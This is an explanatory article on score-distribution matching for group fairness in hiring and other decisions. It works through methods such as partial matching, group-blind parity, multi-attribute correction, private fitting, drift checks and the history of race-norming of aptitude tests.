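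Each score equals the share of people with that score who are qualified, counting men and women together. But among both women and men, those with the lower score are more often qualified than those with the higher one. People with the higher score are more often qualified overall only because most of them are men, who are more often qualified in this example. Matching men's and women's scores by rank keeps the order within each group, so the employer still prefers the candidates who are less likely to be qualified.

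Okati and colleagues correct such reversals by merging neighbouring score levels until a higher level never means a lower outcome rate in any group. In an example using American census survey data, with groups based on citizenship, this reduced 15 score levels to nine. The employer could apply this correction before matching, but it needs outcome data and creates more tied scores. Calibrating the scores separately for each group also removes the reversals, but Okati and colleagues found that without knowing the group, this is often impossible or leaves only a few distinct scores.

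Neither method adds information that the model lacks. An ROC curve shows how well a model separates qualified from unqualified people by plotting the share of qualified people selected against the share of unqualified people selected as the threshold changes. An increasing map changes where a given threshold falls on a group's curve, but it doesn't change the curve. In *FROC*, Vummintala, Das and Gujar adjust scores so that the two groups' curves nearly coincide, but they can do this only by adding randomness that lowers the better curve, which is again levelling down. Improving B's curve requires a better model or more informative data about B.

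### What a gap in scores means

The 15 selections from B in the opening example may not be mistakes if the employer's records of who is qualified are wrong. Suppose the records are old performance ratings, and managers used to give poor ratings to good workers from B. B might then have 50 qualified people, as A does, although the records show only 20. If the model ranks the other 30 just behind the first 20, all 35 people selected from B are qualified. Matching then corrects for the managers' bias, because the employer selects 70% of the qualified people in each group and no unqualified people.

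This is the best case for matching, and it requires the bias to explain the whole gap and leave the order within B unchanged. If managers underrated some workers from B much more than others, a model trained on their ratings may rank people in B wrongly, and matching will preserve that order.

Some score gaps between groups reflect real differences in the outcome. Parikh and colleagues give breast cancer as an extreme example, since few men develop it. If a hospital matched the distributions of men's and women's risk scores, it would flag equal shares of men and women, and with a fixed number of scans, many women at risk would not get one. A doctor who saw only the matched scores would also be unable to tell that women's risk is higher.

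A gap can also be both real and unjust. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants, of whom 180 men and 20 women are qualified, because past discrimination kept women from gaining the necessary experience. A hiring committee judges 90% of applicants in each category correctly:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
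| All judged qualified | 194 of 500 (39%) | 66 of 500 (13%) |
| Share of these who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

A hiring committee can have the same error rates for men and women even though its positive judgments mean much less for a woman than for a man. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that most people would see no unfair bias in such a committee, so fairness can't require that a positive judgment mean the same for every group. Philosophers such as Brian Hedden and Robert Long disagree and treat calibration as the criterion that matters. Lippert-Rasmussen is less sure how to resolve this conflict than he is that algorithms and hiring committees should meet the same standard.

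The example is also a hard case for matching. To select 130 men and 130 women, the employer would replace 64 men whom the committee judged qualified with 64 women whom it judged unqualified. On average, about 53 of those men are actually qualified, and fewer than one of the women is. The women would still lack the experience they were denied before they applied. An employer could defend equal selection as a way to give women that experience now, but this is an argument about remedying past injustice and doesn't show that the scores were wrong.

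*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* tries to separate bias from real differences by comparing only people of equal ability. In its example, a school predicts students' grades, and both the predictors and the grades reflect systemic bias. The method estimates each student's ability and matches the scores of boys and girls of the same ability. This addresses unfairness that ordinary matching can miss. For instance, the overall score distributions for girls and boys might already coincide even though the model underrates able girls and overrates less able ones.

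Nobody observes ability directly, so the paper assumes that a known formula recovers it from a student's features and group. It also assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group. The second assumption implies that differences between the groups' average grades don't come from ability, so someone who believes they do will not accept the method's answer.

### Evidence about the cause of a gap

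The employer needs evidence from outside its past outcome records to tell a real difference in performance from a bias in the ratings. Either one can produce exactly the same records, and a model trained on them will produce the same scores.

In an audit study, researchers send employers matching applications that differ only in a name suggesting a particular gender or race. If the replies differ, recruiters treat equally qualified people differently, and a model trained on their past decisions has probably learned to do the same. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The usual fairness measures then suggested parity, but a comparison with data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

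An audit study provides little information about how many people in each group are qualified, because it compares only equally strong applications. In Lippert-Rasmussen's example, it would find no bias, although nine times as many men as women are qualified. A difference in replies to equally strong applications therefore supports some correction, but it doesn't show that the whole gap between groups comes from bias.

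The employer can also look for a second measure of the same outcome that doesn't depend on the same people's judgment. If managers rate B's salespeople lower but the two groups' sales are equal, the ratings are suspect. The same question arises with COMPAS, where Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as a future arrest. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so a survey of victims or offenders might show a different gap. In medicine, Parikh and colleagues mention that the recorded rate of a disease can rise in one group after doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit that group better. If the gap between groups shrinks after such a change, at least part of it was due to measurement.

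A third approach is to compare the later performance of people with the same score. If applicants from B who scored 0.50 do better than applicants from A who scored 0.50, the model underrates B, and raising B's scores would make them more accurate. If the two groups do equally well, the outcomes don't support an adjustment. The comparison depends on how well performance is measured, and an employer can make it only for people it hired. A recruiter who demanded more from B's applicants in interviews will have hired unusually good ones, which makes B look underrated even if the scores are right.

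### Matching people who have the same outcome

An employer that accepts its outcome records can aim for equal error rates instead. It then matches the score distribution of qualified people in A with that of qualified people in B, and does the same for unqualified people. Groups with different base rates keep different overall distributions, because they contain different proportions of qualified and unqualified people. In the opening example, the employer could then use one threshold to select all 50 qualified people from A and all 20 from B.

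Parikh and colleagues also tested this kind of alignment, again during training. The gap in error rates fell on six of the seven tasks, for example from 0.28 to 0.08 on the Adult data, and the AUC never fell by more than 0.03. The gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28 on the crime data, where one subgroup had fewer than 80 cases. Selection rates stayed unequal, with a gap of 0.27 on the Dutch data.

This approach can also hide real differences. Suppose patients in one group usually have a more severe form of a disease than patients in the other. Matching the scores of all patients with the disease gives severe cases in the first group the same scores as mild cases in the second. A doctor who uses the scores to decide whom to treat first would delay treatment for some of the most urgent cases.

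The employer can't choose the right map for a new applicant because the choice depends on the outcome, which it doesn't yet know. A single increasing map for each group can match the score distributions of both qualified and unqualified people only if the groups' ROC curves coincide. If the curves differ, a map that equalises the chances of qualified applicants leaves a gap among unqualified ones, or the reverse.

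| Method | Outcomes of past applicants | Information about a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matching | Not needed | Score and group |
| Partial matching, with θ chosen by error rates | Needed to choose θ | Score and group |
| Separate maps for each true outcome | Needed to fit the maps | Score, group and outcome, which is unknown |
| Separate maps for each predicted outcome | Not needed | Score, group and an outcome guessed from the score |

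Equalizing error rates requires data on outcomes, and working without that data is one of the main advantages of matching. Using that data also brings back any bias in the records, because error rates that are equal when measured against biased ratings may not be equal in reality.

### Choosing the dial for equal error rates

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues keep the ordinary map onto the Wasserstein-2 barycenter and use outcomes only to set the parameter θ. For each value of θ, they measure the difference between groups in the share of qualified people selected, averaged over 100 random thresholds. They choose the θ with the smallest average difference. The same procedure works for unqualified people, or for both kinds of error together.

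Suppose, in the earlier example with equally large groups, that A's top three applicants and B's top two are qualified. They originally score 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 in A and 0.50 and 0.70 in B:

| θ | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Average gap over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.70 | 16.7 points |
| 0.4 | 0.56, 0.74, 0.86 | 0.56, 0.74 | 7.0 points |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.80 | 7.5 points |

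Full matching overshoots slightly, because B's two qualified applicants now tend to outscore A's three. The average gap is lowest at θ = 0.4.

The best θ is easy to find because the average gap is a convex function of θ, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. At any rank among a group's qualified people, the partly matched score changes linearly with θ. The gap between the groups at that rank is the absolute difference between two linear functions, which is convex, and averaging over ranks keeps it convex.

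Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested the method on two tasks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, one with groups based on race and one with groups based on sex. They used a logistic regression for the first and a support vector machine, another standard kind of classifier, for the second, and averaged the results over ten trials. Gaps are in percentage points:

| Task and measure | Original | Full matching by Jiang and colleagues | θ chosen by error rates |
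|---|---|---|---|
| Race: average gap among high earners | 21.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Race: largest gap among high earners | 43.0 | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Race: average gap in combined errors | 14.2 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Sex: average gap among high earners | 6.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Sex: average gap in combined errors | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

On the race data, the best settings were about 0.73 for high earners and 0.75 for combined errors, or about three quarters of the full adjustment. This partial adjustment lowered the AUC from 0.834 to 0.816, while full matching lowered it to 0.800.

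The chosen θ clearly improves on full matching for the largest gap on the race data and for high earners on the sex data. For the average gap among high earners on the race data, the improvement is smaller than the variation between trials. For combined errors on the sex data, full matching made the gap worse, and the chosen θ barely changed it. Adjusting θ can only move the scores along one path, and error rates may not be equal at any point on it.

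The figures for combined errors can also understate the differences between groups. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues add each group's two error rates, so if one group has more false rejections and the other more false acceptances, the differences can cancel. This would explain why the original gap on the race data is 14.2 points for combined errors but 21.9 for high earners alone.

### Guessing the outcome from the score

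Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, propose methods that need no outcome data. Their models score pairs of database records by how likely both records are to describe the same thing, such as one product listed in two online shops. The outcome is whether they actually do. The methods match score distributions and, despite the paper's title, don't calibrate scores in the usual sense.

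The disparity measure takes the gap between groups in selection rates among true matches, averaged over all thresholds, and adds the same gap among non-matches. Comparing the groups' AUCs would be simpler but can miss disparities at particular thresholds. For one model on a set of academic publications, the AUC was 93.3% for records with a female author and 93.9% for the rest, but the share of true matches found differed noticeably at some thresholds.

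They propose two algorithms. Calib is ordinary matching onto the Wasserstein-2 barycenter. C-Calib works in four steps:

1. Find the two clusters in the stored scores, which in this field usually lie near 0 and 1, and place a cut-off halfway between their centres.
2. Label every stored pair above the cut-off a predicted match and every other pair a predicted non-match.
3. Label the new pair in the same way.
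4. Map the new pair's score by rank, using only stored pairs with the same predicted label.

In a worked example with 15 stored pairs, a new pair from the majority group scores 0.34. Calib averages the two stored scores at the same rank, 0.31 from the majority and 0.46 from the minority, and returns 0.37. C-Calib ignores pairs above its cut-off of 0.57, which lowers the minority score at that rank to 0.39 and keeps the result close to 0.34.

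The main tests used seven public benchmarks and five neural-network models. On product listings from Amazon and Google, where Microsoft products formed the minority group, the model HierGAT gave these results:

| | Original | Calib | C-Calib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap among true matches | 15.0 points | 26.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Gaps among matches and non-matches, added | 19.5 points | 30.9 points | 7.4 points |

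Ordinary matching thus made the error rates much less equal, while C-Calib reduced the total gap by more than 60%. C-Calib lowered HierGAT's AUC by only 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.99 for Calib. Across the other models and datasets, Calib sometimes reduced the gaps in error rates and sometimes increased them. Some of the datasets are too small to support firm conclusions. The beer dataset, for example, had only 91 test pairs, about 14 of them true matches.

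Both algorithms took their ranks from the scores of the test pairs, which favours the algorithms. When Moslemi and Milani fitted Calib on the training pairs instead, it left larger gaps in selection rates. On a dataset of songs from iTunes and Amazon, fitting Calib on the test pairs cut one model's average gap from 13.8 points to 0.65, but fitting it on the training pairs didn't reduce the gap.

A more basic limitation of C-Calib is that nobody's score crosses the cut-off, apart from the effect of the small noise used to break ties. Everyone below the cut-off receives an average of scores below it, and everyone above receives an average of scores above it. An employer that uses this cut-off as its threshold would therefore make the same decisions as before, with the same gap in error rates. The method can equalise error rates only at other thresholds.

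It also depends on how well the score predicts the outcome. Moslemi and Milani prove a bound on the remaining gap that has one part for sample size and another for the share of pairs with a wrong predicted label. More data reduces the first part but not the second, unless some cut-off separates matches from non-matches perfectly. Record matching comes close to this, and HierGAT's AUC on the product listings was 96.9%. Job applicants' scores are usually less decisive, with many people in the middle. If the model underrates qualified applicants from B, C-Calib will label many of them unqualified and match them with A's unqualified applicants, leaving them below the cut-off.

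## Applying the map to new people

Once the employer has fitted the map, it needs only each group's sorted reference scores, the groups' population shares, and the applicant's score and group to score a new applicant. It can reduce the first two to one table per group that lists each reference score beside its replacement. The binned version needs only 100 rows per group.

Such a table can reveal personal information when a group is small. If the reference sample includes only three people from B, the table lists their scores. The group label is usually a bigger problem, because some new applicants won't state it and the employer must record it the same way as in the reference sample.

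### Applicants who don't state their group

In the running example, the groups are equally large and everyone moves onto the Wasserstein-2 barycenter. An applicant who scores 0.50 receives 0.35 in group A and 0.65 in group B. If the employer leaves the score unchanged when the group label is missing, an applicant with this score can keep 0.50 by withholding the label, which is a gain in A but a loss in B.

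The employer could instead treat everyone who declines to answer as a third group and rank them among themselves. The three groups then have the same score distribution. But if the people from A who decline score higher than the people from B who decline, that difference remains, because the map applies the same increasing function to all their scores.

### What happens when the guess is wrong 10% of the time

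Some employers guess the group from a name or an address. Suppose the employer fitted the map on true labels but uses guesses for new applicants:

| Score in A | Guessed correctly | Mistaken for B | Score in B | Guessed correctly | Mistaken for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
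| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.55, 40% of each group pass if their group is guessed correctly. If it is guessed wrongly, 80% of A and nobody from B pass. When 10% of the guesses in each group are wrong, regardless of score, the selection rates are 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44% in A and 0.9 × 40% = 36% in B. Using guessed labels therefore still reduces the gap by four fifths, from 40 percentage points to 8.

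The result is worse if the errors fall on people near the threshold. Suppose all the wrong guesses are for applicants who scored 0.50. In A, these people pass instead of failing, and in B they fail instead of passing, so the rates become 50% and 30%. This 20-point gap is the largest possible, because wrong labels can change the decisions for at most 10% of each group. In practice, the errors are likely to cluster somewhat by score, because the guess and the score often depend on the same features.

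An employer without any true group labels would have to fit the map on guessed labels too. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this fails even though only 10% of the guesses are wrong. In one of two equally large groups, 80% of people score between 0 and 0.5 and the rest between 0.75 and 1. In the other, 60% score between 0.5 and 0.75 and the rest between 0.75 and 1. The best guess assigns everyone who scores up to 0.5 to the lower-scoring group and everyone else to the higher-scoring one. This misclassifies the 20% of the lower-scoring group who score between 0.75 and 1.

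Matching the guessed groups adds 0.3 to every score up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from every other score. The guessed groups then have identical distributions. But at a threshold of 0.55, 60% of the actual lower-scoring group pass, compared with 40% of the other, so the correction reverses the gap. An employer that checked parity with the same guesses would not detect this.

Guesses that someone belongs to a group are even less reliable when the group is small. If B makes up 10% of applicants and the employer guesses wrong for 10% of each group, half of the people it guesses are from B are actually from A.

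### The best score that doesn't use the label

Group-blind methods use a person's features to estimate the probability that they belong to each group, then adjust the score using those probabilities instead of assigning the person to one group. The employer therefore needs the vendor's score, the person's features, and group labels for the people in the reference sample.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study the most accurate prediction that satisfies strong demographic parity without using the label. For two groups, and under a mild condition on the data, they prove that exactly one such prediction exists and that it depends on only two numbers. One is η, the best ordinary prediction from the features. The other is proportional to

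Δ = P(A | features)/p_A − P(B | features)/p_B.

If the groups are equally large, an applicant who is 90% likely to be from A has Δ = 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6, and one who is equally likely to be from either group has Δ = 0.

The size of Δ matters because features that are equally common in both groups add equally to both score distributions. Only the excess has to match. The method therefore pairs people whose features are more typical of A with people whose features are more typical of B, and gives each pair the same score. If the predictions are h₁ and h₂ and the values of Δ are d₁ and d₂, the common score is

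(|d₂|h₁ + |d₁|h₂)/(|d₁| + |d₂|).

Suppose an applicant with a prediction of 0.80 and Δ = 1.6 is paired with an applicant who has a prediction of 0.50 and is 70% likely to be from B, so that Δ = −0.8. Both receive (0.8 × 0.80 + 1.6 × 0.50)/2.4 = 0.60. The first applicant's prediction moves twice as far as the second's because the first applicant's group is more certain. An applicant with Δ = 0 keeps the original prediction.

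With known labels, this formula reduces to the average of the groups' scores weighted by population share, as in the theorem of Chzhen and colleagues. Without labels, there is no explicit formula for the whole map, because the pairing depends on two numbers per person and sorting can't produce it. A computer has to search for the pairing that minimizes the sum of (h₁ − h₂)²/(|d₁| + |d₂|) over all pairs.

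Unlike rank matching, group-blind scoring can change the order within a group. The two applicants in the example end up tied at 0.60 even if both are from A. A third applicant from A with a prediction of 0.70 and Δ = 0 overtakes the one whose prediction was 0.80. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the original predictions violate parity and the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty, every group-blind score with parity must tie some people from the same group or reverse their order.

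The method still uses group membership indirectly. Divol and Gaucher point out that it relies on an estimate of the missing group label, so a feature can change a person's score just because it predicts their group, even if it is irrelevant to the job. Someone from B whose features are typical of A is treated much like a member of A.

When an employer has group labels, applying a threshold to the best fair score gives the best fair decisions. Divol and Gaucher find that without labels, this holds at every threshold only if the best decisions are nested, meaning that anyone the employer would accept when selecting few people would also be accepted when it selects more. They show that some data violate this condition.

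### Partial parity without labels

Generali Lince and colleagues extend the result to partial matching. Their method, FAUST, minimises the squared change in the predictions plus λ times a penalty for the remaining disparity. They solve this problem for two penalties.

With a squared Wasserstein-2 penalty, each pair closes a share λD/(1 + λD) of its gap, where D = |d₁| + |d₂|. In the example, D is 2.4, so setting λ to 0.42 closes half the gap and the two applicants receive 0.70 and 0.55. At the same λ, a pair whose group membership is much less certain, with D = 0.4, closes only 14% of its gap. If the labels are known, D is the same for everyone and the method becomes the simple dial θ.

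The other penalty is the total variation distance, which measures how much the two distributions fail to overlap. Moving two scores closer together reduces it only if they become equal. The method therefore merges a pair completely if (h₁ − h₂)²/D is at most λ, and otherwise leaves both scores alone. The applicants with 0.80 and 0.50 both move to 0.60 if λ is at least 0.0375. This all-or-nothing rule may be hard to explain to someone just beyond the limit.

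To fit FAUST, the employer estimates η and Δ for every person in the reference sample, computes the pairing and the new scores, then trains a small model to predict the new score from η and Δ. Generali Lince and colleagues tested it on law students' grades and on crime rates in American communities, using ten random splits of each dataset. FAUST came close to the trade-off achievable with known labels and ran up to 28 times faster than FairReg, an earlier group-blind method. Using guessed labels instead gave a worse trade-off than FAUST and, on the crime data, a worse one than FairReg too. The Wasserstein penalty did better than the total variation penalty, even when the researchers measured disparity by total variation.

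The crime data, at least, are a favourable test because they include demographic features that probably make the group easy to estimate. FAUST handles only two groups, and its accuracy on new people has no formal guarantee yet. If the employer has an unreliable group label, such as a guess from a name, it can add the label to the features instead of treating it as correct.

An employer that needs parity at only one threshold can use the simpler method in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024). It starts from the ordinary yes-or-no decisions and reverses some of them. It computes a bias score for each person by dividing the evidence about group membership by the model's confidence in its decision.

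Suppose the employer selects everyone who is more likely than not to do well, and this favours A. An applicant with a 55% chance of doing well and Δ = 1.6 has a confidence of 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10 and a bias score of 16. With a 75% chance, the confidence is 0.50 and the bias score is 3.2. The method reverses the decision about the less certain applicant first. A rejected applicant with a 45% chance and Δ = −1.6 also has a bias score of 16, and so is selected instead. Chen and colleagues prove that reversing all decisions beyond some cut-off on this score is the most accurate way to reach a given gap, provided that the estimated probabilities are right. But choosing the cut-off requires outcome data, and the method doesn't match the groups' whole score distributions.

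### Several attributes at once

An employer may want parity by sex, race, age and disability together. If each attribute has two categories, there are 16 combinations. If the attributes are independent and the smaller categories make up 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% of applicants, the rarest combination contains one person in 1,000. A reference sample of 10,000 would include about ten such people, which makes their ranks very uncertain.

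It is tempting to match the scores for each attribute separately, since each category then has plenty of people. But this can leave the combinations completely unequal. Suppose there are four equally large combinations of sex and race:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Half of the men and half of the women score 0.70, as do half of the majority and half of the minority. The scores already satisfy strong demographic parity for each attribute, so matching the distributions separately for each one changes no scores. At a threshold of 0.50, the employer selects all minority women and no majority women.

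In *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) propose correcting for one attribute at a time. They state that, in any order, this gives the same result as matching all the combinations of attributes to their common barycenter. The example shows that this isn't true in general when each step compares whole categories, such as all men with all women. The common barycenter would give everyone a score of 0.50, but the separate steps leave the scores of 0.70 and 0.30 unchanged.

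The underlying idea works if the employer nests the steps. The employer first matches men and women within each race, which gives each race a single distribution, and then matches the races. The weighted averages combine into the overall barycenter, so all four combinations of race and sex end up with the same distribution. But this brings back the problem of small samples, because the employer has to rank each minority woman against other minority women.

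Hu and colleagues tested their version on census data for 600,041 people in southern American states, with sex and race as the attributes. They measured unfairness for each attribute separately and added the two figures. When the model predicted the logarithm of income, this total fell from 0.378 to 0.019 and the squared error rose from 0.547 to 0.596. When it predicted whether income exceeds $50,000, the total fell from 0.354 to 0.009, compared with 0.207 for a Fairlearn toolkit method with the same accuracy. These results show near-parity for each attribute but not for combinations of sex and race, because the measure would also be zero in the example above.

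Correcting for only some attributes can also harm groups defined by another. In a simulation by Hu and colleagues with three attributes, making the scores fair on two of them increased the disparity on the third. In the income data, correcting for race alone lowered the average prediction for women outside the minority, who already had lower predictions than men. Adding a small correction for sex kept women's average unchanged.

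Chen and colleagues instead limit the largest gap in selection rates on any one attribute. This prevents a good result on sex from hiding a bad one on race, but it can also miss gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes. An employer should at least measure the gaps for combinations that include enough people, even if it can't match all of them.

### Attributes without natural groups

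Age, income and skin tone vary continuously, so the employer has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* chooses the boundaries from the disparities themselves. Its algorithm, FairGroups, divides the scale into small intervals and searches for the grouping that maximises

Σ P(group) × (selection rate in the group − overall selection rate)².

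A group scores highly on this measure if it is large and its selection rate is unusual. With two groups, the sum equals the squared gap in selection rates times the product of the groups' shares, so a tiny group with an extreme rate doesn't dominate it.

The main test used 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, and a neural network that predicted whether annotators had called the person attractive. The researchers acknowledge that this label is biased and chose it for illustration. The model selected women with darker skin less often, and for the darkest tones the disparity was larger than in the annotations. They formed six groups in three ways and matched the scores within each grouping:

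| Grouping | Accuracy | Dependence on skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick scale, a standard division of skin tones | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| K-means, which clusters tones with similar selection rates | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

The last column gives the strongest correlation obtainable by transforming the predictions and skin tone, which is zero if the two are independent. FairGroups removed 69% of the dependence and the Fitzpatrick groups removed 25%, at almost the same accuracy. The choice of group boundaries therefore strongly affected how much dependence matching removed. Boundaries fitted to a second collection of 26,906 faces were similar, although the same model made the predictions for both collections.

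Dividing a continuous attribute into groups has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Two people with almost the same skin tone can fall on either side of a boundary and receive different adjustments, while differences within a group remain. More groups would reduce the remaining differences but leave fewer people in each. The skin tones are also only estimates made by a separate model from the photographs.

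### Keeping the reference sample private

People may be reluctant to disclose their group if the employer's map could reveal their records. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* limits this risk with differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing any one person's record changes the probability of any resulting map by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, a much stricter limit.

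The method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of scores into k bins and calculate what share of the whole sample falls into each combination of group and bin.
2. Add random noise to every share. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and its scale is equivalent to 2/ε people.
3. Repair the result, since noise can make some shares negative and cause a cumulative distribution to fall where it should rise.
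4. Compute the barycenter and the map from the repaired distributions alone.

The last step needs no further noise because it does not use the original records. The map sends each person in some bins to one of several destinations at random, so people with equal scores may receive different results.

Noise equivalent to a few people matters only if the group is small. With ten bins and half of group B in the lower five, the noise gives B's estimated rank at the median a standard error of about 4.5/ε people:

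| People from B | Sampling error at the median | Added by noise, ε = 1 | Added by noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 4.5 points | about 45 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.04 points | 0.4 points |

The paper's bound on the remaining gap follows the same pattern. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the part due to privacy scales as √k/(nε) and the part due to sampling as √(k/n), where n is the number of people in the smallest group. Using fewer bins reduces both parts but makes the scores coarser, and with a single bin, parity is perfect because everyone receives the same score.

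In tests on law students' grades and on crime data, the privacy setting made little difference except at the strictest level or with very many bins. The smallest groups in the two datasets had 628 and 679 people. At ε = 0.1 on the law data, 36 bins gave a better trade-off than 60 almost throughout. Aiming for exact parity could reduce accuracy without improving fairness, because the map then fitted the noise. The researchers used the true outcomes in place of a model's scores to isolate the effect of the adjustment, so the tests don't measure the total error of a real system.

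This protects the people in the reference sample. A new applicant still has to disclose their group.

### When scores drift after fitting

The map assumes that new people's scores are distributed like the reference scores. Suppose they still are in A, but B's scores have all risen by δ, perhaps because more experienced people now apply. Let u be the share of each group that the threshold was meant to reject. An applicant from B passes if their score exceeds Q_B(u), the old score at rank u. After the shift, this happens if their score would previously have exceeded Q_B(u) − δ. B's selection rate therefore exceeds A's by

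u − F_B(Q_B(u) − δ),

which is the share of B's old scores that lay within δ below the cut-off.

A shift matters more when more of the scores lie near the cut-off. If B's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, a rise of 0.04 would reopen a gap of 0.04/0.8 = 5 percentage points. If they were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, the same rise would reopen a gap of 20 percentage points.

Parity can fail even if both groups' scores rise equally. If A's scores were spread over a wider range than B's, an update to the vendor's model that added 0.04 to everyone's score could raise A's selection rate by 5 percentage points and B's by 20. A change in the groups' sizes is less serious, because the old map still gives equal distributions if the distribution within each group stays the same, although the population weights in the barycenter are out of date.

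### Checking and refitting

The employer can detect drift without waiting for outcomes. If the map still fits, the percentile ranks of new applicants from each group should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30% of them should be at or below rank 0.3. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest departure from this pattern. When the new batch and the reference sample each have 1,000 people from a group, chance produces a departure of more than 6 percentage points about 5% of the time. With 100 people in each, that threshold rises to 19 points, so a monthly check on a small group will detect only large changes. An employer that runs the test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year for each group.

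Refitting the map on only recent applicants removes old data but increases sampling error. Suppose 100 people from B apply each month, and drift shifts the median score by one percentile point per month. If the employer uses the last w months, the data are on average w/2 months old, which causes an error of about w/2 points. The sampling error at the median is 5/√w points. The sum of the squared errors, w²/4 + 25/w, is lowest when w³ = 50, which is a little under four months. The best window is shorter if drift is faster and longer if the group is smaller.

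The employer can also update the quantiles after every applicant. A standard rule for tracking the score q at rank u is

new q = q + c(u − 1{x ≤ q}),

where x is the latest score, c is a small step, and the last term is 1 if x is at most q and 0 otherwise. With c = 0.01, the estimate for rank 0.9 rises by 0.009 after a higher score and falls by 0.001 after any other. These movements balance when 10% of scores are higher. The rule needs no stored scores, but it reacts slowly if c is small and fluctuates if c is large. It also means that two people with the same score and group may receive different results a week apart, so an employer filling one vacancy should keep the map fixed until it has scored everyone.

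### Shortlists

A map fitted on all applicants can also fail if someone has already removed part of the pool. Suppose a recruiter first discards everyone with an original score below 0.50. In the running example, this leaves four of the five applicants from A and two of the five from B. Their matched scores are 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 in A and 0.65 and 0.80 in B.

At a threshold of 0.55, the employer selects two people from each group. They make up 40% of each group's applicants, but half of A's shortlist and all of B's. If the employer lowers the threshold to 0.30, it selects 80% of A's applicants but still only 40% of B's, because no score adjustment can bring back the people the recruiter discarded.

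Refitting the map on the shortlist equalises selection rates among those who remain. If the employer then chooses half of each group on the shortlist, it takes two people from A and one from B, or 40% and 20% of the original applicants, so the recruiter's disparity remains. An employer that wants equal rates among all applicants has to match the scores before the first cut.

The same problem arises in reverse if the company kept scores only for people it interviewed. A map fitted on those scores reflects only the strongest applicants from each group, so it will misplace almost everyone else.

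### Matching in deployed systems

Published accounts of live systems mostly describe something narrower than matching whole score distributions. The skin-tone study, which concerns make-up recommendations based on selfies, describes deployment as a future possibility. Meta's ad system is meant to balance the mix of people who see an ad and doesn't give groups a common score distribution.

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described in 2019 how LinkedIn reorders the results in its search tool for recruiters so that the shares of men and women near the top reflect their shares among all candidates who match the search. If 40% of those candidates are women, the first ten results should include at least four women and the first 25 at least ten. When this holds at every length of the list, men and women have nearly equal selection rates wherever the recruiter stops reading, as they would after rank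 matching within that search.

The system reorders one list at a time and doesn't produce adjusted scores that a company could compare across searches. It also starts with only the candidates who match the search. If a recruiter requires ten years of experience and this excludes more women than men, the results can meet the standard at every list length while women remain less likely to appear at all.

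## Laws on adjusting scores by group

Starting in 1981, the US Employment Service, which worked with the states to match job seekers with vacancies, reported aptitude test scores as percentiles within racial groups. This was an early form of score distribution matching. Congress banned the practice in employment in 1991, and the ban is still the main legal obstacle to matching applicants' scores in the United States.

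The scores came from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which tested reasoning, perception and dexterity. Gottfredson's critical 1994 account, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, puts the average black score about one standard deviation below the average white score, and the average Hispanic score about half a standard deviation below it. An office that sent employers its highest scorers would have sent few people from either group.

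### Percentiles within racial groups

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the 1989 review of the test, describes the conversion:

1. The office combined an applicant's raw test results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs.
2. It looked up each score in a table for the applicant's group, which was black, Hispanic or "other". The table gave the applicant's percentile among people of that group.
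3. It referred applicants to employers in order of percentile, and reported the percentile without naming the group.

Gottfredson reports that, for one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

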